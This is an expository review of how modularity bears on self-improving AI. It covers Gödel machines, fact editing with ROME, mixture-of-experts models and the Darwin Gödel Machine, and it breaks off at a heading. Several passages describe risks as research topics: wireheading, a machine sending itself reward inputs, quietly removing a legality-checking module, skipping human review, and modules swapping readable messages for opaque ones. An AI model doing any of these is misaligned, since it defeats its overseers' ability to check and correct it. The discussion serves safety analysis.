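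The small networks are also evidence against a strong version of the general principle, that any system that learns many different tasks will develop separate parts for them. The softplus and tanh networks both learned the same 11 tasks to more than 95% accuracy on each, but only the softplus networks had neurons that could be switched off without harming the other task. In Shi and colleagues' networks, the specialised parts were much more compact and distinct when training included a penalty on weights. The tasks alone therefore do not determine how modular a network becomes, and two systems with the same abilities may react very differently when someone changes one of their parts.

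## Why modularity would matter to a system that changes itself

When a system changes its own parts, each new change builds on the earlier ones. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, knew of no working program that kept getting better at improving itself. Researchers have since built agents that rewrite some of their own components, but many of the arguments about how modularity would help such systems predate these agents and rest on reasoning rather than experiments.

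### Designing new modules

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, asked what a mind running on a computer, whether an AI or a copy of a human mind, could do that a human mind cannot. If it could read and edit its own program, it could change how it thinks. In the simplest case, it would replace an algorithm it already uses with a better version described in a paper. Better algorithms can bring very large gains. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

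A digital mind could also design modules for tasks that it handles badly. Sotala expects specialised modules to do better than general ones because they can exploit regularities in a problem. Many problems that no computer can solve efficiently in general have fast solutions for special cases. One of his examples comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a module that would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although different light reaches the eye. The module would likewise recognise when two programs that look nothing alike do the same calculation.

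The most valuable module to improve might be the one that designs the others. A better arithmetic module helps only with tasks that involve arithmetic, but a better design module improves every module it makes, possibly including its own successor. Sotala therefore thinks that improving the design module would have a "disproportionate effect".

The effect could still fade quickly. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to improve. The faster version uses the same methods to rewrite code and just finishes sooner. To keep improving for longer, a module designer would have to get better at finding improvements, not just faster.

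Sotala uses "module" in Barrett and Kurzban's functional sense, but his argument requires parts that can be replaced and connected as well as specialised. A mind can exchange an old algorithm for a new one only if the old one is replaceable, and it can add a new module only if the rest of the mind can use its output. For example, a module for perceiving code would be useless if the parts that write programs could not use its results.

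He acknowledges that most of the advantages he lists depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify. Designers could build an AI with this in mind, whereas a copy of a human brain might be hard to change even for its owner. Intelligence may turn out to be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. Such a mind could be very modular and still improve slowly, because a better version of one trick would not improve the others.

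### The size of the search

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from a 2018 Japanese paper), Takahashi treats self-improvement as a search and asks whether an agent with a fixed amount of computing power can find a design that is faster or more capable than its own. If the design is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, the agent can divide the search into much smaller ones, looking for a better version of each module separately and treating the connections between modules as one more problem.

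Suppose an agent has six modules and ten candidate versions of each, and it wants the best combination. If every module affects how well every other one works, the agent must test all 10⁶ (one million) combinations to be sure of finding the best. If no module affects any other, it can test the ten versions of each module separately while leaving the rest unchanged, which takes 6 × 10 = 60 tests.

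Modules may also interact only in pairs. Six modules form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of versions, so trying all the pairs takes 1,500 tests. The differences grow quickly with the number of modules:

| How the modules interact | Tests with 6 modules | Tests with 20 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Every module with all the others at once | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |
| In pairs, and any pair may interact | 1,500 | 19,000 |
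| In pairs, and each module has only one partner | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not at all | 60 | 200 |

The smaller numbers hold only under certain conditions. The agent needs a score that changes when one module gets better. If a test reports only whether the whole system is perfect, the agent has to search through whole combinations, like Simon's thief without the clicks. Testing in pairs will miss a problem that appears only when three particular versions are combined. If modules still interact weakly, as they do in a nearly decomposable system, the 60 tests will find a good combination but not necessarily the best.

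The search also covers only designs that divide the work the way the current one does. If the best design merged two of the six modules or split one of them, it would not be among the million combinations. An agent that keeps its modules fixed can therefore search quickly but may miss larger improvements.

Takahashi warns that nobody has tested whether designers can build an agent with human-level abilities as a nearly decomposable system, or whether the wiring of the human brain is nearly decomposable. The research on large language models does not settle the question, because their skills were much less separable when researchers changed more neurons.

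The time each test takes also matters. Takahashi links the maximum speed of self-improvement to how fast an agent can predict or simulate the effects of a change. If each test takes an hour and the agent runs one at a time, 60 tests take two and a half days, 1,500 take about two months, and a million take 114 years.

### How errors accumulate

A change to one module may also break another. Suppose that each change has a 5% chance of breaking each of the five other modules, independently of the rest. The chance that one change leaves all five intact is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which may seem acceptable. But twenty changes give a hundred opportunities for something to break, and the chance that nothing does is

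0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. If the modules are less tightly coupled and the chance is 1% instead of 5%, the result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even in this better system, someone who made twenty changes without checking them would more often than not end up with something broken.

These figures apply only if nobody tests the whole system along the way. The agent could instead test all six modules after every change and undo any change that broke one. If the tests catch every fault, all the modules will still work after twenty accepted changes, and coupling will only increase the number of attempts needed. The agent will need about 26 attempts on average if each change has a 5% chance of breaking each of the other modules, and about 21 if the chance is 1%.

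Real tests miss some faults. If they catch each one with a probability of 90%, the chances of having every module intact after twenty accepted changes are as follows:

| Chance of breaking each other module | No tests | Tests that catch 90% of faults | Tests that catch every fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59% | 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 100% |

Good tests can thus make up for a lot of coupling in a system this small, but they make up for less as systems grow. If each change had a 5% chance of breaking each of 50 other modules, only one change in 13 would pass a perfect test, so twenty accepted changes would take about 260 attempts. With a 1% chance, they would take about 33.

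Sotala suggests that a digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modify each one differently, test them intensively over a long period and delete those that were no better. Long tests matter because, as with the heater in Simon's building, the effect of a change may take time to reach other parts. But the tests will reveal a fault only if they include the situation that triggers it.

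Testing a change also requires deciding what counts as passing. Yampolskiy points out that general-purpose software may improve in one area and get worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is better. If a change adds three points in arithmetic and takes away two in grammar, someone has to decide how much each skill matters before the test results can be used to decide whether to keep it. Modularity would make such trade-offs rarer but would not make them easier to judge.

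### Proving that a change is an improvement

Some researchers have looked for a way to know that a change is good before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary task, which need not be very good, and a second program that searches for proofs.
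2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code. For each, it tries to prove that making the change now would lead to higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. This may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Utility here usually means the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. If *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and the machine stops at time *T*, then

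*u* = expected value of *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for rewrites, so it will turn down a small improvement if it would do better by waiting for a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is in this sense the best available, given its initial assumptions and its limits on time and memory.

Those assumptions, or axioms, have to describe almost everything that affects the outcome: how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the initial program is, what earns reward, what each action costs, and how the environment may respond. If the axioms leave out something important about the environment, the machine may correctly prove that a change is useful and still be worse off after making it.

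The machine must also ignore any improvement it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so a few good rewrites may be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. Lack of time is probably a much larger obstacle. Yampolskiy writes that searching all possible programs for a provably better one would succeed in theory but is not feasible in practice, and he counts Gödel machines as a variant of this approach. Schmidhuber's searcher improves on this by trying short programs that generate proofs instead of listing every proof in order of length. That helps with proofs that are long but regular, but proofs about a complicated environment may not be regular. The AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson hold that only experiment makes self-programming tractable.

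A Gödel machine needs no modules, because the theorem it must prove before changing itself is about the whole machine. For the same reason, a proof about one part is not enough to justify a change. Suppose an agent wants to replace the routine that sorts its memories by date, and proves that the new routine is faster and always returns a correctly sorted list. Whether the agent as a whole does better also depends on its planner. The new routine might take up memory that the planner needs, or it might put memories from the same day in a different order, which matters if the planner reads only the first ten.

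An interface would let the agent split this proof in two. It could first prove that the new routine stays within certain limits on time and memory and keeps items with the same date in their original order. It could then prove that the rest of the system works with any routine that does so. The agent could reuse the second proof for every later version of the routine, so modularity could make proofs much shorter, provided that the interface covers everything the rest of the system relies on. That is a realistic hope for a sorting routine. If the planner is a trained network, however, researchers usually cannot state what it needs from its input precisely enough to prove anything about it, and they have to test it instead.

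### Goals as a module

A system that can change any of its parts may also be able to change its goals. Sotala sees some advantages in this, since a digital mind could remove human feelings such as boredom and tiredness, or never have them. But it might also change itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, which AI researchers call wireheading. His example is a copied human mind that cannot bear the deaths of its friends and gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. It may then no longer want to repair itself. Even without wireheading, a mind that alters its motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals. Sotala mentions the same two protections as for other changes: a formal proof that the goals stay the same, and long tests on modified copies.

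A Gödel machine has some protection of this kind, because it evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function and would adopt a new goal only if doing so served the old one. But this protection is of little use if the original goal describes the wrong thing. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives, whatever caused it. A machine that found a way to send itself that input could prove that doing so would increase its reward.

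A system's goals would be easier to protect or correct if they formed a separate part. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* argues that this is possible. An effective agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting, but different systems can supply them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to change careers, for instance, supplies the goal, describes the situation and carries out the plan, while the chatbot supplies the plan itself. Many agents based on language models already receive their goal as a written instruction, which anyone with access can rewrite.

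But the planner may have goals too. People can plan for a goal they don't hold, as when they work out how a burglar would break into their house so they can make it safer. According to the essay, though, it may be hard to build a very capable planner without accidentally giving it some motives of its own, which could distort its plans. If so, replacing the system's written goal would change only part of what it does.

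A system may also have a goal that none of its parts has. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a company that uses several AI systems to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that should score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of making the company rich by lawful means, but together they plan for it.

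In this example, the designers intended the combined system to pursue a goal. That goal depends on several parts, so altering one can change it. If someone removes the system that checks for legality, the other three will work as well as before and will produce plans to raise earnings by any means. Separability is normally an advantage, but here it would make it easy to remove a safeguard without any loss of performance that might alert someone. Carlsmith also thinks that modules that interact in complicated ways could come to pursue a goal together without anyone having planned it.

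In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how separate components could carry out self-improvement. He objects to the common picture of a single agent that rewrites itself until it is far more intelligent than people. In his model, some AI systems do basic research and produce better algorithms. Others use these algorithms to build systems that do practical work such as engineering design. AI as a whole could improve very quickly this way, although no component has the task of improving its own structure or of bringing about some state of the world. This counts as self-modification only if the whole collection of components is treated as one system.

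Drexler expects competition to keep components focused on their tasks, because anything else they did would waste resources. He also argues that a group of systems need not behave like one agent, especially if some of them propose plans and others look for faults. But he accepts that people could combine such services into an agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about how likely this is.

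One objection to Drexler's model is that a component good enough to plan difficult projects might be as hard to control as the single agent he wants to avoid. In a later version of his proposal, Drexler clarified that he was dividing up roles, and that one very capable AI model could fill any or all of them. This makes the proposal more realistic but weakens the protection it offers. If the planner and the critic are separate modules in the program but use the same language model's weights, they may share the same blind spots, and retraining that model will change both at once. In his retrospective on the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that its general model still fitted the development of AI well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

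### Oversight and the speed of change

Modular systems give people more places to intervene. Carlsmith notes that humans can do some of the tasks themselves, including checking what the other parts produce. In his example, a real panel of judges could replace the system that predicts their verdict. Drexler adds that modularity helps engineers find the source of a fault. They can also restore a module's previous version if a new one causes trouble. Specialised systems may also be less dangerous. Carlsmith thinks an AI that is good at a particular kind of scientific research, but not at hacking or persuasion, could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, and much safer.

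The same properties make change faster. An agent with independent modules needs fewer tests to find improvements and fewer attempts to make them work. Different groups, or different copies of the agent, can work on separate modules at the same time. Sotala expects digital minds to share skills as self-contained modules, so that once one mind has mastered a skill, all the others can have it. In the extreme case, a whole population of minds would rely on a few modules for nearly everything, and a fault in one of those modules would reach every mind.

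As the search gets shorter, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an agent has chosen six new modules and a person needs a day to examine each one. If the search took 1,500 hourly tests, or about two months, the six days of review add roughly 10%. If it took 60 tests, or two and a half days, the review takes more than twice as long as the search. The people who run the system then have a much stronger reason to shorten or drop the review, although it is as useful as before.

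Carlsmith expects this pressure to grow as AI systems get faster and people become the slowest part of the process. He adds that a human step is no safeguard if it doesn't really constrain what the system does. Drexler is more optimistic. He thinks people will keep control of important strategic decisions, because strategy rarely depends on speed and an AI that could make an excellent decision could equally well offer a list of excellent options. But he thinks basic AI research needs little human oversight, and that this oversight need not slow progress. This seems the weakest point in his case, at least for a system that modifies itself, because a flaw in an algorithm that other systems use as a building block could spread to all of them.

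People can also learn more from the boundaries between modules when they can read what passes across them. If a plan is written in English, a critic or a human reviewer can read it and object before anyone acts on it. But *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* suggests that ordinary text may not be the most efficient way for components to exchange information. A system that improves its own interfaces might therefore replace readable messages with lists of numbers that suit its modules better. Its performance would improve and every module would pass its tests, but people could no longer understand the messages between modules.

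## Changing one part of a trained neural network

Han and colleagues damaged a language model's arithmetic while leaving most of its other skills intact, by giving misleading activity to a small set of neurons. Improving a skill is harder than damaging it, because the changed part has to do something useful and work with the rest of the network. Correcting a single fact is one of the smallest useful changes.

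### Rewriting a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts:

1. They ran the model on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. The correct next word is "Seattle".
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle", which made the correct answer less likely.
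3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activity at one point in the network, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Near that layer and position, the feed-forward layers contributed much more than the attention layers.

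Their editing method, called ROME, treats part of one feed-forward layer as a memory. A matrix of weights, *W*, turns a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key, *k*) into a list that represents what the model recalls about it (the value, *v*), so that *Wk* = *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers compute its key *k*\* and search for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the weights so that *k*\* produces *v*\*, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible:

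new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. It steers the change away from directions that many keys share.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other subject. Suppose for simplicity that *C* is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and that every key has length 1. The denominator is then 1, and the output for another key *k* changes by

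(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\* · *k*)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If the overlap is 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of the change intended for the Space Needle. A more realistic *C* can reduce the overlap between particular keys but cannot remove it for all of them. A layer with *n* inputs can have at most *n* keys at right angles to each other, and a language model probably stores facts about many more subjects than that.

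A tenth of a change may be too small to alter an answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They checked whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the question, and whether it kept the true answer for similar subjects, such as other physicists:

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | True answer kept for similar subjects |
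|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary training of one layer on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After the same training with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| After ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did much less harm than ordinary training, though it still lost 2.7 points on similar subjects. Its success doesn't show that the old fact was stored only in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact.

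They designed ROME to change one fact at a time, so these scores don't measure what happens after many edits in a row. The formula suggests that side effects could build up. Suppose an unedited subject's key overlaps by 0.1 with the keys of 100 edited subjects, and each edit changes its own subject's output by the same distance. If the changes point in unrelated directions, the unedited subject's output moves by about 0.1 × √100 = 1 times that distance, as much as a deliberate edit. If they all point the same way, perhaps because all 100 edits move buildings to Paris, it moves by 0.1 × 100 = 10 times the distance. Later edits would disturb earlier ones in the same way. An agent that corrected its own facts one by one might therefore corrupt others, even if each correction passed its test. Calculating many edits together can avoid part of the problem, because the calculation can account for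 all the new keys. Meng and several colleagues developed such a method in a separate paper.

### Facts that should change together

An edit can also change too little. RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model draws the right consequences from a new fact. A made-up edit, "Anna has a brother called Ben", illustrates its six kinds of question:

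| Kind of question | What the model should answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Ben has a sister called Anna |
| Composition with a fact about Ben | Anna's brother is a dentist, if Ben is a dentist |
| Composition from another subject | Carl's wife has a brother called Ben, if Carl's wife is Anna |
| Another name for the subject | Dr Smith has a brother called Ben, if Anna is Dr Smith |
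| Preservation | Anna's other brother is still her brother |
| Relation specificity | Anna's birthplace is the same as before |

According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights, including ROME, average less than 50% on such tests and do particularly badly on logical generalisation and composition. Putting the new fact in the prompt works better. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right just by repeating the fact.

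Newer kinds of model may have the same difficulty. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes 100 single edits to models that fill in masked words across a text instead of writing from left to right. On facts that two versions of the editing procedure had both changed successfully, one model scored 33% on logical generalisation across nine facts, and another scored 50% across eight. These scores are weak evidence because they come from so few facts.

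An edit can cause unwanted changes to facts that seem unrelated to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same person or thing from effects on facts that are merely close to the edited fact in the model's internal activity. It estimates the risk from the cosine similarity between the activity patterns for two facts. For patterns of length 1, this is the same calculation as the overlap between keys.

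A boundary around each fact would prevent these unwanted changes, but it would also prevent changes that should follow from an edit. The model holds Anna's brother and Ben's sister as two separate facts, although they describe the same relationship. ROME also stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Better separation between facts would make each edit safer, but someone would still have to work out which other facts need editing.

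### What an expert does

Some language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, where an ordinary model has one. A small network called the router chooses which of them to use for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. In OLMoE, one of the models that *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) describes, each layer has 64 experts and works as follows:

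1. The router calculates a probability *p* for each expert from the token's current activity, *x*.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest probabilities.
3. Each selected expert *E* processes *x*, and the layer adds up the results, weighted by probability:

   output = sum of *p* × *E*(*x*) over the selected experts

This design lets a model have many more weights without using all of them on every token. Nothing in it requires an "expert" to specialize in a subject such as medicine or law. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer and grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. A medical text contains all of these, so the model needs most of its experts to process one. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts that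 the model used most for a subject, scores on that subject fell by more than 10 points.

They then trained a model, EMO, with one extra rule. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, and every token must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually sticks to one subject, experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics, even though nobody had labelled the documents. When EMO kept a quarter of its experts, its score on a subject fell by about 1 point, and when it kept an eighth, the score fell by about 3. The complete model scored lower than the standard one on four of five groups of tests, by at most 1.9 points.

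These results don't show that the model can handle other subjects without the mathematics experts. In a preliminary test of replacement, Wang, Bhagia and Min took out 32 experts, trained them further and put them back among the other 96. The complete model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts had done alone, perhaps because the router still sent some tokens to the other experts.

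Parts that train together can come to depend on each other even if they specialise. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained image networks in which all the groups of neurons stayed active during training. The groups specialised but worked poorly alone.

### Experts modelled on brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, decided in advance what each expert should do. They made four copies of every layer in two small language models and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, after four networks in the human brain. The router sends each token to one copy. Training had three stages:

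1. The experts learned from 3,055 worked examples. Another language model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should process it.
2. The router learned to choose between the experts, which stayed frozen.
3. The whole model trained together on 939,000 examples.

The specialisation largely survived the last stage, and removing an expert significantly reduced performance on tests in its domain. When the researchers removed the expert they intuitively judged least relevant to each test, the average score rose from 38.7 to 39.2 in one model and from 36.3 to 37.4 in the other. Ordinary models trained on the same data averaged 37.7 and 35.8, so specialisation did not lower scores and may have raised them slightly. In the conference version, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) claim that their model outperforms or matches comparable ones.

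These experts are specialised and, to some extent, separable, but all four adjusted to each other in the last stage of training, which was by far the longest. Replacing the social expert would therefore probably mean repeating at least some of that training.

### Experts trained apart

Hospitals and companies may be unable to share the data that a language model could learn from. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a way for them to contribute to a model without sharing it. Each contributor starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters, and does the following:

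1. The contributor copies the public model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert, and puts it beside the original ones.
2. The new expert trains on the private data, together with the numbers that tell the router when to choose it. The rest of the model stays frozen.
3. The contributor hands over only the expert and its router numbers, which then go into a combined model with everyone else's.

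The frozen public model serves as an interface, so experts trained separately can be combined because each was trained to work with that same model. In a test with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the public model scored 36.9 on average and the combined model scored 46.7, without any joint training. Briefly training the router on public text raised the combined model's score to 47.8. When the experts were trained without the frozen public expert alongside them, the combined model scored only 38.8.

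A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. A version trained with equal computation and half the data scored 46.3. Keeping the experts apart therefore lowered the score by about 4 points compared with the best result, and by little or nothing for the same amount of computation. The combined model was also worse at programming than a separate model trained further on code alone (17.3 compared with 22.4).

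Shi, Bhagia and colleagues later added four more experts without retraining the existing ones. When they removed the news expert, the larger model became worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, which is good evidence that the expert is separable. But the larger model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time, compared with 7 billion in the public model, so some of its better performance may come from its size.

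### Adapters and merged models

One way to add a skill with fewer resources is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original model stays frozen. In the common low-rank design, a layer with weight matrix *W* and input *x* outputs *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*, where *A* reduces the input to a few numbers and *B* expands them again. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter that reduces the input to eight numbers contains 65,536.

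An adapter is easy to undo, because removing it restores the original model exactly. But ROME's edit is a rank-one version of the same mathematical form, so an adapter can have the same side effect on any input that overlaps with the rows of *A*. Two adapters may also interfere when both are active, because each was trained without the other. An adapter also depends on its base model, because its weights correct the output of that model's *W*.

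Merging combines several models by averaging their weights. This can work if the models' weights have stayed similar, but may fail badly if they have not. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 turn an input of 1 into 6, and so do −2 and −3. The average weights are 0 and 0, so merging these two equivalent networks produces one that always outputs 0. If the second network had weights of 2.2 and 3 instead, the merged network would output 6.3, between the original outputs of 6 and 6.6.

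Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found both outcomes with larger models. They trained copies of one chat model for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged the weights. When the copies had gone through only the final stages of training, the merged model averaged 36.9 over seven abilities, compared with 31.3 for the original. When the mathematics and code copies had also gone through a long earlier stage of training on specialised text, the merged model scored only 6.5. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this earlier stage made the models too different to merge well.

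### Replacing an expert in a chat model

Their own method, BAR, adds experts to a chat model in much the same way as FlexOlmo, but freezing everything outside the experts did not work. Learning to use tools, for example, requires new tokens for calling them. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 on this skill when the parts of the model that read and write tokens were frozen, and 46.4 when they could change. In the final stage, when the mathematics and code experts learned by trial and error, all the shared layers had to change. This left the experts with different versions of those layers, so the researchers averaged the versions and trained a new router on a small sample of examples.

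They compared the result with other ways to add the four skills:

| Model | Average of seven abilities | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Separate experts (BAR) | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Further training of the original | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining, final stages only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
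| Retraining, including the long earlier stage | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

Morrison and colleagues also replaced the code expert with one trained for longer on newer data. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other ability changed by more than 1.9 points. They had to train only the new expert and the router. This is good evidence that the code expert is replaceable.

The replacement was not completely isolated, because the shared layers are averages over all the experts and a new expert changes them too. The experts also depend on each other when the model runs. When the researchers let it use only three of its five experts for each token, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 19.5. An expert that can replace another in one system may also not fit a different system, so anyone who upgrades the original chat model has to retrain every expert.

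Separate experts greatly reduce the training needed to add skills repeatedly. If one skill takes one unit of training, adding ten skills one at a time takes ten units, not counting the router. Retraining on all the skills so far after each addition takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units.

### Forgetting old skills

A network that learns a new task may lose the ability to do an old one because training overwrites the weights it used for the old task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In the FlexOlmo experiments, a copy of the public model scored 57.0 on a test of general knowledge before further training on code and 30.0 after it.

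*The Role of Bio-Inspired Modularity in General Learning* (StClair, Hahn and Barenholtz, 2021) proposes preventing this by dividing networks into regions with boundaries that training cannot cross, much as the brain has separate structures for processing sensory information and controlling movement. The paper gives no experimental results. Other methods keep a single network and slow changes to the weights that earlier tasks use.

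FlexOlmo tests such boundaries fairly directly, because its public expert and shared layers stay frozen. The version with code, mathematics and educational text gained new skills without losing the old ones. It scored 59.9 on the general knowledge test, slightly above the public model.

BAR's results are less favourable. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, more than either retrained model's did. Morrison and colleagues emphasise safety, where separate experts scored 1.2 and 3.6 points higher than the two retrained models. They attribute this to forgetting in the retrained models, which learned mathematics and code by trial and error after their safety training. This explanation is plausible, but the safety advantage is smaller than the disadvantage in chat.

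BAR lost chat ability even though the expert that held the original model's feed-forward weights was frozen. The chat score fell to 15.7 when the mathematics expert trained only on mathematics, compared with 40.9 when its training also included general examples. Freezing a part preserves its weights, but the model can still stop using them properly if the router shifts toward another expert or the shared layers change. An agent that adds a part to itself therefore needs to retest its old skills, even if it has not changed the parts that provided them.

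## Agents that rewrite their own components

An agent's harness is easier to change than its model's weights because it consists of text and code that a language model can edit. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system, the DGM, lets a programming agent rewrite its own harness, but not the model's weights, and measures each new version on programming tasks.

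### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The first agent is deliberately simple. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and edits files, but only by showing or overwriting a whole file. The system keeps the working versions of the agent in an archive and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions that have high scores and few working children.
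2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best versions get a further 140.
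5. The child joins the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A version that solves only 30% but has no children yet has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. The system gives low scorers a chance because a change that does harm at first may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

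After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in real Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

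These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the DGM's first agent on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified with its original harness.

### Runs without self-modification or without the archive

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it again with some of them removed. The scores are for samples of each benchmark:

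| Version of the method | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any change | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every change, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full method gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the agents to get better at modifying themselves. The other 11 and 10 points are the evidence that agents that program better also write better changes to their own code. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be chance. On SWE-bench, the full method cost more than twice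 as much as the comparison run, but a larger budget might not have helped the comparison run much, since its scores soon stopped rising.

The gains came from a combination of changes. Some versions could view a file by lines and replace specific text in it. Others made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one, or took earlier attempts into account in later ones. Many later versions descended from the one that introduced text replacement.

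The family tree shows the score after each change, but every change was built on the earlier ones, so we cannot tell from it what any of them would have contributed alone. Different implementations of the same editing feature also led to very different scores, so we cannot judge an improvement by its description alone.

### The same harness with other models

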